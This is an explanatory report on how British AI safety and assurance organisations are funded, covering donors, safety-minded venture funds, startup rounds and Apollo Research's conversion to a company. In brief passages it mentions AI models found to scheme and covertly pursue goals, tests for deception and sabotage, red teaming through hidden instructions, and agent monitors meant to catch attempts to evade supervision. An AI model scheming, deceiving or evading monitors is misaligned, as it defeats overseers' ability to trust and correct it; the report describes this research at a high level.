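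A new group often needs money before it is a legal organisation that can receive it. Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity accepts the donation, keeps it in a separate account and pays the new group's bills and staff. The charity usually takes a small percentage as a fee. It is also legally responsible for the money, so it can refuse any spending that doesn't serve its charitable purpose. The researchers can start work immediately instead of spending months registering, setting up payroll and forming a board.

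Rethink Priorities, an American research charity, sponsored Apollo in this way. That may also have helped with American donors, since Coefficient warned in its governance call that grants to charities outside the United States might need extra checks. But a sponsored project can't sell shares, and it depends on the sponsor's reputation and finances as well as its own. Apollo planned to leave the sponsorship after six to twelve months.

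### Apollo's first two grants

Apollo had enough money to start in 2023 but was $1.4 million short for its first year. It said it could make good use of $7 million to $10 million in extra funding. Salaries were below the market rate, and the team planned to close the gap before hiring anyone else.

Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs in June 2023. The grant exceeded Apollo's funding gap by about $135,000 but was at most 22% of what Apollo thought it could use. In May 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,178,700 for general support, according to Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* (2024). The two grants came to about $3.7 million in eleven months. Apollo did not have to give up shares or show that anyone would buy its work.

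These grants are good evidence that philanthropy can start a safety research group in Britain that customers would not have paid for, but weaker evidence that it can keep one going. Apollo wrote in 2023 that it would ideally rely entirely on philanthropic or public money, which would keep its financial incentives in line with safety, and that it was wary of selling audits or tools. It also said its choice of legal form would depend partly on how much philanthropic money was available and partly on whether it found a product that improved safety. Apollo received other donations, including from a Berlin foundation now called the Global Technology Risk Foundation, but has since become a for-profit company.

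### Funds between a gift and an investment

Some venture funds choose companies partly because they expect those companies to reduce AI risk. These funds still want a profit, but they may invest in a company that an ordinary fund would consider too early or too strange.

McKay reported in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the Safe AI Fund, run by Geoff Ralston, starts by investing $100,000 in a startup. The startup signs a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), which turns the money into shares when the startup next sells shares at an agreed price. *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, a listing for founders, gives a valuation cap of $10 million, which rewards the fund for taking a risk earlier than later investors. If a new investor values the startup at $20 million, that investor's $100,000 buys 0.5% of the company, but the Safe AI Fund's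 $100,000 buys about 1%, because the agreement treats the company as if it were worth only $10 million.

Ralston also meets each founder every week. In *Accelerating Safely*, he offers to help them "figure out how to make something their customers want". This help is useful to a company with a monitoring tool, but it would have pressured a team like Apollo in 2023, which was wary of selling tools, to become a different kind of organisation.

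Halcyon funds both non-profits and companies. Its founder, Mike McCormick, left venture capital and set up first a non-profit and then an investment fund, according to The Delphi Podcast. Halcyon gives new non-profits up to $3 million and makes venture investments, usually of up to $5 million but sometimes much more. Only the investments are meant to earn a return. Halcyon and the Safe AI Fund have also supported British research indirectly, as backers of AISI's Alignment Project.

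The clearest British investment by one of these funds is Juniper Ventures' stake in Apollo. Juniper is a San Francisco firm that invests only in AI assurance, and Apollo was among the first three companies backed by its second fund. DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships and industrial equipment, put $2.5 million into that fund as part of a wider plan to invest in AI assurance. It therefore stands to gain from a larger assurance industry as well as from Juniper's profits.

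Juniper Ventures uses the word "assurance" much more broadly than the British government does. *Juniper Ventures*, a page by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists energy, computer hardware and physical networking among the firm's interests. British founders may therefore find that a fund for AI assurance doesn't mainly back audits or research.

Coefficient also buys shares in some AI and biosecurity firms, but by default it donates them to the Against Malaria Foundation. This lets it fund AI policy work without owning part of a company that might profit from the policy. The foundation said Coefficient expected these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The startup still has a shareholder that wants its shares to rise in value, although the foundation would spend the profits on mosquito nets.

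### How much donors gave in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's figures for 13 donors add up to about $570 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because they count some money twice, since donors also give to one another's funds, and because a few of the 2026 figures are targets. The totals cover the whole world, and British startups received only a small part.

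Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly half of the increase. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher because it counts all the grants from two of Coefficient's funds.

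The largest grants now exceed anything the British government has offered safety researchers. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project launched. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million, which supports about 60 teams. If Apollo were starting today, it could ask for far more than $1.4 million, but it would also compete for staff with much richer non-profits.

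### Few donors and hard-to-check opinions

On the same rough figures, Coefficient provided about 72% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. The field depends on Tuna and Moskovitz more than the 2026 figure suggests, because Moskovitz also paid for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round this year, and Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025. A startup with grants from Coefficient, SFF and BlueDot therefore doesn't have three independent funders, since all three have had money from the same couple.

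A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This lets Coefficient move quickly. It approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after their first conversation. It also means that one sceptical grantmaker can deprive a small group of most of its likely income.

A Coefficient grantmaker argued in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that money was plentiful but people who could judge proposals were scarce, and that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. One reader, who had worked as a temporary evaluator for SFF, found this hard to believe. He named five groups, including Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He said SFF's evaluators spend a month or two choosing such groups, so either the task is easy and Coefficient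 should do more of it, or it is hard and SFF may be doing harm.

The grantmaker replied that a good group might still be short of money because it wanted other donors, or because Coefficient hadn't had time to review it again. In some cases, though, Coefficient knew something unfavourable about a group that SFF had funded. That reply is reasonable but should worry applicants. Two of the field's main donors can disagree about a group because one has private information that the group may never see or get a chance to correct.

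Donors can also change their minds. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation days after announcing it because of the researcher's public statements, which it called objectionable and contrary to its values. Its organisers had already admitted that this year's process caused confusion and delays, and that they had not forwarded some grants its evaluators recommended. A donor may refuse money to someone whose views it rejects, but a tester who can lose a grant over public remarks is less free to speak than supporters of philanthropic funding usually suggest.

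None of this shows whether the research is useful. Apollo's second grant was 42% larger than its first, so Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied, but a renewal mostly shows that the same people still hold the same opinion. People who prefer sales as a test would object to relying on that opinion. Without waiting for customers, donors could check whether AI developers changed a model after reading a group's results, or whether independent researchers could repeat its experiments. OpenAI's decision to call in Redwood is a similar sign, since it could have asked others.

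### Anthropic's flotation

Giving began to increase well before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, partly in anticipation of money from the flotation. Coefficient said in September that it was planning for a possible wave of new donors and wanted organisations to grow early enough to use the money well. It also said that powerful AI might arrive sooner than it had expected, which would have been a reason to spend faster even without new donors.

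Very little of Anthropic's new wealth could have reached a British startup by December. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders up to a year. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' promises to give away 80% of their shares as voluntary and revocable. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company will more than match, but they can leave donations in charitable accounts that have no deadline for paying out.

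Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which was worth about $74 billion in late November. It hasn't said when the fund will start giving money away. If 1% of that sum went to AI safety each year, that would be $740 million, or 40% of what all 13 donors expected to give in 2026.

That much money would reduce the field's dependence on Tuna and Moskovitz but tie it more closely to the AI industry. TNW argued that if AI shares fell sharply, funding for checking AI would shrink just when there was more reason to do it. Two existing donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, already have a connection to Anthropic as early investors. Pollard reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

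A group that tests Claude for deception would face a harder choice if the Public Benefit Fund offered it a grant, because Anthropic owns the fund outright. Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. A small British startup with a few months' cash left may feel unable to refuse such money.

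## What British and American investors have paid for

Two British startups that protect companies' AI systems each raised $30 million in 2026. Mindgard attacks its customers' AI products to find weaknesses, and Geordie AI tracks what a company's AI agents are doing. Hobbhahn and other advocates of for-profit safety work had argued, correctly, that investors would pay for tools like these. Firms that sell compliance software have raised less. Apollo Research has also raised a seed round, but none of the seven firms in the table below works mainly on severe risks from advanced AI.

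Angels are people who invest their own money, and a dash marks missing information.

| Firm and date | Sum | Lead investor | Other backers | Product | Stated use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard, 2023 | £3 million | IQ Capital (UK) and Lakestar (Switzerland) | – | Automated attacks on AI models | Bring the product to market |
| Enzai, September 2023 | $4 million | Cavalry Ventures (Germany) | Seedcamp, Techstart Ventures, angels | Compliance software | Engineering and sales |
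| Holistic AI, March 2024 | Undisclosed | Mozilla Ventures (US) | – | Compliance software | – |
| Mindgard, December 2024 | $8 million | .406 Ventures (US) | Atlantic Bridge, Willowtree Investments, IQ Capital, Lakestar | Automated red teaming | Research, development and US expansion |
| Safe Intelligence, February 2025 | £4.15 million | Amadeus Capital Partners (UK) | OTB Ventures, Vsquared Ventures | Checks on how models handle unexpected inputs | – |
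| Geordie AI, September 2025 | $6.5 million | Ten Eleven Ventures and General Catalyst (both US) | – | Monitoring and control of AI agents | – |
| Geordie AI, May 2026 | $30 million | Balderton (UK) | Crosspoint Capital, General Catalyst, Ten Eleven Ventures | Monitoring and control of AI agents | Engineering and US sales |
| Aveni, June 2026 | £12 million | PXN Ventures (UK) | Puma Growth Partners, Lloyds, Nationwide, Scottish Enterprise | Checks on how staff and AI agents treat financial customers | Product development |
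| Mindgard, August 2026 | $30 million | Album VC (US) | Karma Ventures, .406 Ventures, Atlantic Bridge, IQ Capital, Lakestar | Automated red teaming | Product, engineering, sales and marketing |
| AI Score, probably 2026 | $5.4 million | Fuel Ventures (UK) | GALLOS Technologies, angels | Oversight of a company's use of AI | Product development and sales |

Mindgard and Geordie together raised about £59 million. The other firms disclosed about £35 million, including two earlier rounds for Aveni and AI Score. These are small sums for British AI. UK Private Capital reported that AI and other advanced technology attracted £5 billion of venture investment in 2025, and about half of that went to AI. The four most recent rounds in the table total about £60 million, a little over 2% of that year's AI investment.

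### Mindgard's move to Boston

Peter Garraghan, a professor at Lancaster University, set up an AI security laboratory there in 2016 and co-founded Mindgard in 2022. Mindgard automatically runs a library of known attacks against a customer's AI system. It also makes new attacks by recombining parts of old ones, and it tells the customer's engineers what to fix.

Two venture firms, IQ Capital and Lakestar, funded Mindgard's £3 million seed round. Lancaster University said that intelligence organisations were already using Mindgard's software and that the money would help the firm sell it to ordinary companies. Innovate UK and a research council had also supported Mindgard, which went through the CyberASAP accelerator in 2023.

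The Boston firm .406 Ventures led Mindgard's next round, of $8 million (about £6.5 million, according to BusinessCloud). Dracon and Kwoun (2025) explained in *In the Zone* why their firm invested. They had asked a group of security executives, many from Fortune 500 companies, what worried them about AI, and the executives ranked security well ahead of made-up answers. Dracon and Kwoun then considered firewalls and filters for AI systems but rejected them, because they doubted that these could keep up with unpredictable models. They wanted a product that attacked AI systems before criminals did, and in early 2024 an adviser pointed them to Mindgard, which already made one.

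Mindgard (2024) planned to spend the money on research and development and on entering the American market. It hired a head of product and a marketing chief to help launch the expansion from Boston. In October 2025 Mindgard opened its American headquarters there and made James Brear chief executive, while Garraghan became chief science officer. Brear had already run two technology companies that were acquired, which is useful experience to investors who profit only when they sell their stakes.

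Album VC, a Utah firm, led Mindgard's $30 million Series A in August 2026. Mindgard (2026) announced the round from Boston and planned to expand its product, engineering, sales and marketing teams. IQ Capital and Lakestar, the first two investors, invested again. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* gave the sum as £22.2 million, which brings the three rounds to nearly £32 million. Mindgard has not announced a valuation, so the share of the company it sold is unknown.

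Other developers can learn for free from some of the work these investors paid for. Mindgard says it has publicly disclosed more than 150 serious flaws that its platform helped find, including flaws in the coding tool Cursor and in ChatGPT's limits on image generation. Mindgard can share these for free because each disclosure advertises its product, but that motive wouldn't extend to flaws that no customer worries about.

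### What a sixth of Geordie cost

Henry Comfort, Hanah Darley and Benji Weber founded Geordie in London in early 2025. Comfort and Darley came from the British cyber security company Darktrace, and Weber from Snyk, which makes software for fixing insecure code. Geordie's product searches a company's laptops, cloud services and code for AI agents. It maps the tools and data each agent can reach, warns of risks and can limit what the agents do. The biotech company Owkin installed the product and found three times as many agents as it thought it was running.

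The two American firms behind the $6.5 million seed round were Ten Eleven Ventures, which specialises in cyber security, and General Catalyst, according to *Geordie AI*, a profile of the company. Eight months later Balderton, a London firm, led the $30 million Series A, worth £22.3 million according to UKTN's *Geordie AI raises £22.3m for security and governance platform for AI agents* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*, used company filings to put Geordie's value at about $180 million after the deal. The investors therefore bought about a sixth of the company:

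$30 million ÷ $180 million = 16.7%

The rest of the company was worth $150 million at the same price. A founder who owned 30% before the round would have owned 25% afterwards. This assumes that investors spent the whole $30 million on new shares, because buying existing shares from a founder or early investor would not have diluted anyone.

Geordie had about 30 customers at the time. If each paid $100,000 a year, an invented figure, its annual sales would have been $3 million and the investors would have valued it at 60 times that. They were clearly paying for growth. Balderton's *Geordie Raises $30M to Help Enterprises Securely Adopt Agentic AI at Scale* (2026) reported that annual recurring revenue grew 1,300%, or fourteenfold, in five months. Balderton did not give the starting figure, and a very young company can grow that much by signing a few contracts. An investor who wants ten times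 its money back needs Geordie to sell for at least $1.8 billion, and for more if later rounds dilute its stake.

Comfort told Kahn that the main threat is large software companies using their existing customer relationships to win this market. Microsoft, ServiceNow and OpenAI already offer agent management as part of bigger packages. Comfort thinks companies with agents from several suppliers will want an independent product to watch all of them. The case for venture-funded safety work depends on customers choosing such a product, and 30 customers is an encouraging but small number.

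### Aveni and investors who might be customers

Aveni, a University of Edinburgh startup, checks how banks and financial advisers treat their customers. If an AI agent steers a cautious pensioner into a risky investment, Aveni's new software is meant to flag the conversation, as it would for a human adviser. According to Edinburgh Innovations' *Fintech startup Aveni announces £12m raise* (2026), Aveni would use the money to speed up work on this platform and launch two products for checking AI agents.

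Lloyds Banking Group and Nationwide, a building society, were already shareholders in Aveni and invested again. Both are the sort of business Aveni sells to, though Edinburgh Innovations did not say whether either was a customer. A bank that owns shares in a startup can teach it what compliance staff need and what regulators ask. The bank also has a reason to help the product succeed, even if it never earns the returns a venture fund would want.

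Lloyds partly owns Aveni, so a rival bank may not want to share its customers' conversations with the company. If Aveni checked an AI agent at Lloyds, one of its shareholders would also have an interest in the result. Aveni could reduce both problems by limiting what its shareholders can see and letting someone else check its tests. Geordie has neither problem because its announced backers are all investment firms.

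Scottish Enterprise, a public development agency, also invested. So even this private round contained some public money.

AI Score makes a product closer to Geordie's. It shows managers and boards how their staff and AI agents are using AI, and sets limits on that use. Investors in the $5.4 million round included Fuel Ventures, AI Score's founding investor GALLOS Technologies, and people from technology, finance and national security, according to Tech.eu. AI Score had raised $1 million in November 2025.

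Its seed round was less than a fifth the size of Geordie's Series A but not much smaller than Geordie's seed round. Most of the early rounds in the table were worth roughly $4 million to $8 million, whatever the firm sold. The large gap appears at Series A, where Mindgard and Geordie each raised about twice the £11 million that Aveni raised in 2024. Investors seem willing to make small investments in many kinds of assurance and, so far, to save the largest ones for security. There are so few firms, though, that two more large rounds could change this pattern.

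### Safe Intelligence, Enzai and Holistic AI

Of the firms in the table, Safe Intelligence has the product based most directly on academic research on safe AI. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College London, founded it to sell verification methods from his department. An ordinary test might give a lending model one applicant's details, change the income slightly and see whether the decision changes. Safe Intelligence's software checks a range of such changes together, so it can find a failure that individual tests would miss. It can then adjust the model to make it less fragile. In *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, Silverman gives the example of an aircraft's autopilot that must cope with every change in light that a sunset could produce.

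Amadeus Capital Partners led Safe Intelligence's £4m round because it thought banks and insurers were holding back AI models they didn't trust. The software worked on image models and on models that use tables of data, such as loan applications. Amadeus's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI* (2025) said some of the techniques would apply to language models later. Investors will evidently pay to turn difficult safety research into a product, but Safe Intelligence's first customers were to be lenders and aircraft makers, whose models are much simpler than the most advanced ones.

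Enzai, a Belfast firm that a lawyer and a software engineer started in 2021, sells compliance software. Customers use it to list their AI systems, apply their policies to them and measure whether each one complies. Enzai's lawyers follow new rules around the world. A Berlin fund led its seed round, according to the Irish Times' *Belfast start-up Enzai raises $4m in seed funding round* (2023). In Seedcamp's *Enzai secures $4 million for its global AI Governance platform* (2023), another backer presented expanding regulation as a reason for companies to buy the software.

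Holistic AI, which won Innovate UK grants for its insurance platform, also raised money from American investors. Mozilla Ventures invested an undisclosed sum (Mozilla Ventures, 2024), and Pulse 2.0's *Tola Capital* lists Holistic AI among the companies backed by Tola, a Seattle fund. Mozilla Ventures resembles a safety-minded fund because it invests in companies it thinks will improve the technology industry, but its interests are much broader than severe risks.

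### Does American money lead to American customers?

When two European firms funded Mindgard's first round, the company talked about reaching businesses in general. Once .406 Ventures, a Boston fund, was leading its second, Mindgard planned an office in Boston. The choice of city suggests that the fund had some influence, although Boston also has many security companies whose staff Mindgard could hire.

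Garraghan also had a commercial reason to go. He told TechRound that the United States was a "key strategic market" where AI use was surging and demand for security was growing fast. If the largest customers were American, Mindgard would probably have opened an American office whoever owned its shares, though perhaps later and in another city.

Geordie provides a partial check, because a British firm led its largest round and the money is still going mainly to engineering and American sales. RegTech Analyst's *Geordie AI closes $30m Series A to secure AI agents* reports that Balderton partner James Wise joined the board, so a British investor with a say in the company's plans supported the move. But American firms had led Geordie's seed round and invested again in the second round. Comfort had also been Darktrace's chief operating officer for the Americas, so he knew the American market before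 any fund backed him.

Aveni and AI Score have British lead investors and announced no American plans. Aveni's product explains this better than its investors do. Aveni built its language models for British financial services, using British data, and its customers answer to British regulators, so an American bank would need a different product. Mindgard can sell the same product in both countries because hidden instructions can fool American chatbots as easily as British ones.

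Holistic AI fits either explanation. It began at University College London and raised money from American investors, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists California as its headquarters.

A European firm can also attract customers because it isn't American. NeuralTrust of Barcelona raised a $20 million seed round in June 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents* that the company offers European banks and governments an alternative to American security products. Advai makes a similar appeal to the British armed forces. Mindgard may find those customers harder to win now that its chief executive works from Boston, but it presumably expects American companies to more than make up for them.

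### Foreign investors and British tax reliefs

Foreign investors are common in British venture capital, especially in larger deals. According to UK Private Capital, rounds with a foreign investor received about 4% of the money in deals under £1 million in 2025, and over 85% in deals above £50 million. These percentages include the full value of each such round, so all of Geordie's Series A would count, including Balderton's part.

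A startup with a British lead investor may still be funded with foreign money, because venture funds invest other people's savings. UK Private Capital found that foreign pension funds put 16 times as much into British private capital as British pension funds do. A startup that wants to avoid depending on foreign investors would have to ask its British fund where the money came from.

The British government encourages early domestic investment through tax reliefs. The Enterprise Investment Scheme (EIS) lets people who buy new shares in qualifying young companies take 30% of the cost off their income tax. They must normally keep the shares for at least three years, and they then pay no capital gains tax on the profit. A related scheme for the youngest companies gives 50% relief on smaller sums. Venture capital trusts (VCTs) offer similar benefits to people who would rather buy shares in a fund.

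An angel who puts £10,000 into an assurance startup through EIS gets £3,000 off that year's tax bill. If the startup fails, the angel can set the remaining £7,000 loss against income. For someone who pays tax at 45%, that saves another £3,150, so the state bears £6,150 of the loss and the angel bears £3,850. If the shares triple in value, the £20,000 profit is free of tax.

These terms make British angels more willing to back a company before it has customers. The November 2025 Budget greatly increased the amounts companies can raise under EIS and from VCTs. Enzai and AI Score both named angels among their investors, though neither said whether anyone had claimed relief. The rules don't favour security over audits or research, but the company must intend to grow, which could exclude a consultancy that is content to stay small. A charity can't use the schemes at all because it has no shares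 to sell.

### What business leaders had heard of

DSIT's 2024 assurance study included a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Nearly all had heard of risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%), but fewer had heard of bias audits (62%) or red teaming (35%), the technique behind Mindgard's product. Yet Mindgard has raised about ten times as much as Enzai, which sells compliance software.

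Many businesses have had compliance audits of their accounts or health and safety for years, so even leaders who have never paid for an audit of an AI system know the term. They can also go to a large consultancy for one. A startup has more room in a market that few leaders know about, if it can afford to educate them. Garraghan told TechRound that educating people was a constant challenge, because his team had to keep explaining AI risks to customers and investors who were experts in other fields.

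The survey also reached the wrong people for Mindgard's purposes, since a general business leader may never have heard of red teaming even if the company's head of security runs such exercises every year. When Mindgard announced its new chief executive, it cited research by the analysts 451 Research in which four out of five enterprises had adopted security for generative AI or planned to. That figure may overstate the market, because it includes companies that only plan to buy and it appeared in a press release. But it comes from a survey about information security, which is closer to the market Mindgard sells in.

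DSIT's figures are more worrying for compliance firms. Only 44% of the leaders felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. The others could become customers of Enzai and Holistic AI, but many leaders had a limited understanding of assurance and may not have known that they could buy help. Most customers wanted assurance to protect their reputations, according to the economic analysis. A company with that motive may stop checking its systems once it has a reassuring report, unless a law requires it to continue.

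### The EU's later deadlines

Many compliance firms were counting on the EU AI Act. It applies to British companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and DRCF research cited by DSIT suggested that British customers increasingly had it in mind when they looked for assurance. The Act's strictest rules for businesses cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of these systems must, among other things, manage the risks, keep detailed records and show that each system meets the requirements before selling it.

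Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 29 June that year the EU adopted a law that postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies couldn't be sure how to prove that they complied.

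A delay of 16 months can ruin a startup. A hypothetical firm that raised £3 million in January 2025 and spends £150,000 a month has enough money for 20 months, until just after the original deadline, when it expected customers to rush to buy. If customers wait for the new date, the firm needs another £2.4 million to survive until then. It would have to raise that money from investors who have just seen the deadline move, and they could demand a much larger share of the company in return.

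Some investors had assumed that the law would guarantee demand. Fuel Ventures, AI Score's lead investor, also backed Numonic, which helps media companies track where their digital content came from. Fuel Ventures' founder described the EU AI Act at the time as "a regulatory forcing function creating inevitable demand", according to Startup Mag (2026). He may be right about Numonic, because the EU kept its rules on labelling AI-generated content. Generators that went on sale from 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from that date, and older ones had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). But compliance firms that sell mainly to makers of high-risk systems have learned that demand created by law can shift after they have spent money preparing for it.

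There is still some reason to buy despite the delay. A bank with hundreds of AI systems might need a year just to list them, so it could sensibly start now. Another change may help firms that test for bias. A tester often needs data on ethnicity, which privacy law protects, to find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists, among the changes now in force, a wider legal basis for using personal data in some bias checks.

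The firms that raised the most in 2026 didn't depend on the timetable. Geordie and Mindgard sell protection against agents that leak data or follow an attacker's instructions, and companies can lose money from those failures whatever the law requires.

### What funding announcements leave out

Companies announce funding partly to attract customers and staff, so they choose what to include. They rarely disclose how much each investor put in, whether all the money has arrived, or whether customers are paying full price or trying the product for free. The names of rounds can also mislead. Lancaster University called Mindgard's £3 million a seed round, and .406 Ventures used the same term for the $8 million round that followed.

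The missing terms can matter more to founders than the valuation. Venture investors commonly have the right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. Suppose investors with that right pay $30 million for a sixth of a company that later sells for $60 million. A sixth of the price would be $10 million, but they can take their $30 million first, which leaves $30 million for the owners of the other five-sixths. The founders might therefore hold out for a bigger sale and turn down an offer that would have kept the product going. Shares that qualify for EIS relief can't carry this right, so British angels usually get paid after the venture funds.

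British company filings fill some of the gaps. A company must report new shares and the price paid for them to Companies House. Anyone can read these reports there, along with the company's articles, which set out the rights of each class of share. Agreements between shareholders, which often contain vetoes, are not made public. The filings need careful reading. Kahn's article first gave a different valuation for Geordie, then replaced it on the day of publication with the $180 million figure from the filings.

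Databases of funding rounds can contain much larger errors. ZoomInfo lists a $200 million financing for Holistic AI, far more than any other firm in the table has raised. A French startup that once used the same name probably raised that money. Anyone who added up ZoomInfo's figures would conclude that investors had put several times as much into British compliance software as into AI security.

The biggest gap in the evidence is firms that failed to raise money, since nobody announces a rejection. *The Startup Coalition’s new AI Index* (Berchem) describes a list of 1,000 British AI startups that have together raised £20.2 billion, 98% of it from private sources. But the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, chose the firms by how much private money they had raised. Private money would therefore dominate the list whatever its share across all startups, and the list leaves out firms that relied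 on grants or closed before they found an investor.

This table has the same weakness. DSIT counted 84 specialist assurance firms in Britain in 2024, many times the number listed here. Some of the others will have raised money without announcing it or had enough sales not to need it, and some will have closed. If 20 security startups sought a Series A and only two raised one, starting a security company was risky, however impressive those two rounds look. Companies House keeps records of dissolved companies, so a researcher could trace what happened to the 84, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

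## What happens to research when a firm takes investment

Apollo Research spent more than two and a half years as a project of an American charity, funded largely by donations. In January 2026 it became a company with outside shareholders. It has published its plans and results both before and since the change, so its research in the two periods can be compared. Conjecture, another London firm, by contrast raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors, intending to spend it on research.

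### Why Apollo became a company

Apollo Research (2026) said its main reason was that customers increasingly wanted its research and its tests of AI models, and it doubted that a non-profit could serve them on a large scale. It also expected AI safety to become a big market and wanted to help shape it. Hobbhahn makes a similar argument for safety products. Apollo had been warier of selling its work in 2023.

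Apollo mentioned at its launch that it might become a company, and it says it was open about this with the foundations that supported it. Open Philanthropy presumably accepted the possibility when it made its two early grants.

Apollo chose to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), an American type of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. If shareholders object to unprofitable research, the directors can point to this legal duty. But the law does more to allow such spending than to require it. In Delaware, where many of these companies register, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue directors for neglecting the purpose, so a dissatisfied donor could not sue.

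### The seed round and the purchase from the non-profit

50Y, an American venture firm, led Apollo's seed round. Nine other backers joined it, including Juniper Ventures, Ralston's Safe AI Fund and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not publish how much it raised or what share of the company it sold. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take, which should have let it turn away any who disliked its plans.

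The investment was for Apollo's product, which a separate team builds. Gifts still pay for some of the research and part of the governance work, which includes advising governments on rules for AI. Researchers therefore don't have to justify each paper by the sales it generates. The two sides can still compete for the time of the chief executive, Hobbhahn. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists him under "Monitoring & Product", while other people lead the science and governance teams.

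The new company also needed the rights to work that the non-profit had already done. A charity can't give its assets to private shareholders, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value this intellectual property and bought it at that price. If the price was too low, the shareholders got part of the value of donor-funded work for free. Methods for testing AI models have little sales history to base a valuation on, and Apollo published neither the price nor the name of the valuation firm.

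In January Apollo had not decided what to do with the old non-profit. It promised to spend the remaining funds on the non-profit's mission, for example by supporting other people's work on AI evaluation. If money from the seed round paid for the intellectual property, some of it may fund research that earns the investors nothing.

### Mission seats on the board

Apollo Research's board had three seats at the time of the conversion. The company reserved the third for a "mission director" and will reserve the sixth for another if the board grows that large. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

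One seat in three, or two in six, gives mission directors a third of the votes. Their share would be lower in between:

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% |

The other directors can outvote the mission directors whatever the size of the board. Apollo announced no veto for mission directors, even over a sale of the company, and did not explain who can appoint or dismiss them. It said it was still working on further safeguards.

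A director without a veto can still ask awkward questions, see information that outsiders can't and resign in public. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, so Apollo's other directors have reason to think he would resign from Apollo too if he lost confidence in it. But he could do that only once, and the board would then lose the director who had objected.

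### Apollo's research before and after

In its first year Apollo studied deception in AI models and tried to understand their inner workings, a field called interpretability. It also took paid work. Apollo says that AISI contracted it to develop tests for deception, and that it looked for weaknesses in a service that let OpenAI's customers retrain models. In December 2024 it tested six leading models and found that several could scheme, or covertly pursue their own goals, when researchers strongly nudged them towards a goal. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes evaluation and interpretability as the firm's two kinds of technical research and includes plans for more testing of models before release.

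| | December 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Project of a charity | Public benefit corporation |
| Offices | London | London and San Francisco |
| Main areas of work | Evaluations, interpretability, governance | Science of scheming and evaluations, monitoring, governance |
| Product | None | Monitoring software for coding agents |
| Latest work with OpenAI | Tests of the o1 model before release | Four-month assessment inside the company |

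Apollo Research still publishes research that is hard to sell. Its home page, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, featured a paper from 3 December 2026 on why some traits become more common in models during training. Developers might use the answer to find the cause of bad behaviour, but anyone can read the paper for free. A governance paper from November argues that policymakers need to see more of what happens inside AI companies. Apollo also continued to test models for developers, and in July it checked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

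Interpretability is no longer one of Apollo's main research areas. Apollo's summary of 2025 lists tests for all the major AI developers, research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, and policy work, but no interpretability. The investors probably did not cause this change, because Apollo seems to have narrowed its research before the seed round. The timing doesn't entirely rule out commercial reasons, since a founder already planning to sell monitoring tools might have narrowed the research in the same way.

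By May 2026 Apollo had opened its San Francisco office and was hiring for both its scheming research and its monitoring work, according to Apollo Research's *Our blog*. It had technical openings in both cities. The new office puts staff close to OpenAI and many other potential customers. It also suits the research, because evaluators who work inside a developer have to be where the developer is. Apollo assigned six people to its OpenAI project that November, nearly as many as the eight who had founded Apollo.

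Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors companies' coding agents in real time and can restrict what they do. Apollo says Watcher covers trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a month, for growing companies that build agents and for multinationals. That suggests serious use, but agents can use enormous numbers of tokens on routine work, and the figure doesn't show how many customers Watcher has or what they pay.

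In January Apollo planned to start with the companies leading in building or using agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market. This is close to the drift towards ordinary business customers that Hobbhahn had warned about. Apollo says it chooses problems whose solutions should also apply to more capable systems. An outsider could check this by looking at what the monitor catches, since attempts to evade supervision would be more relevant to severe risks than badly written code.

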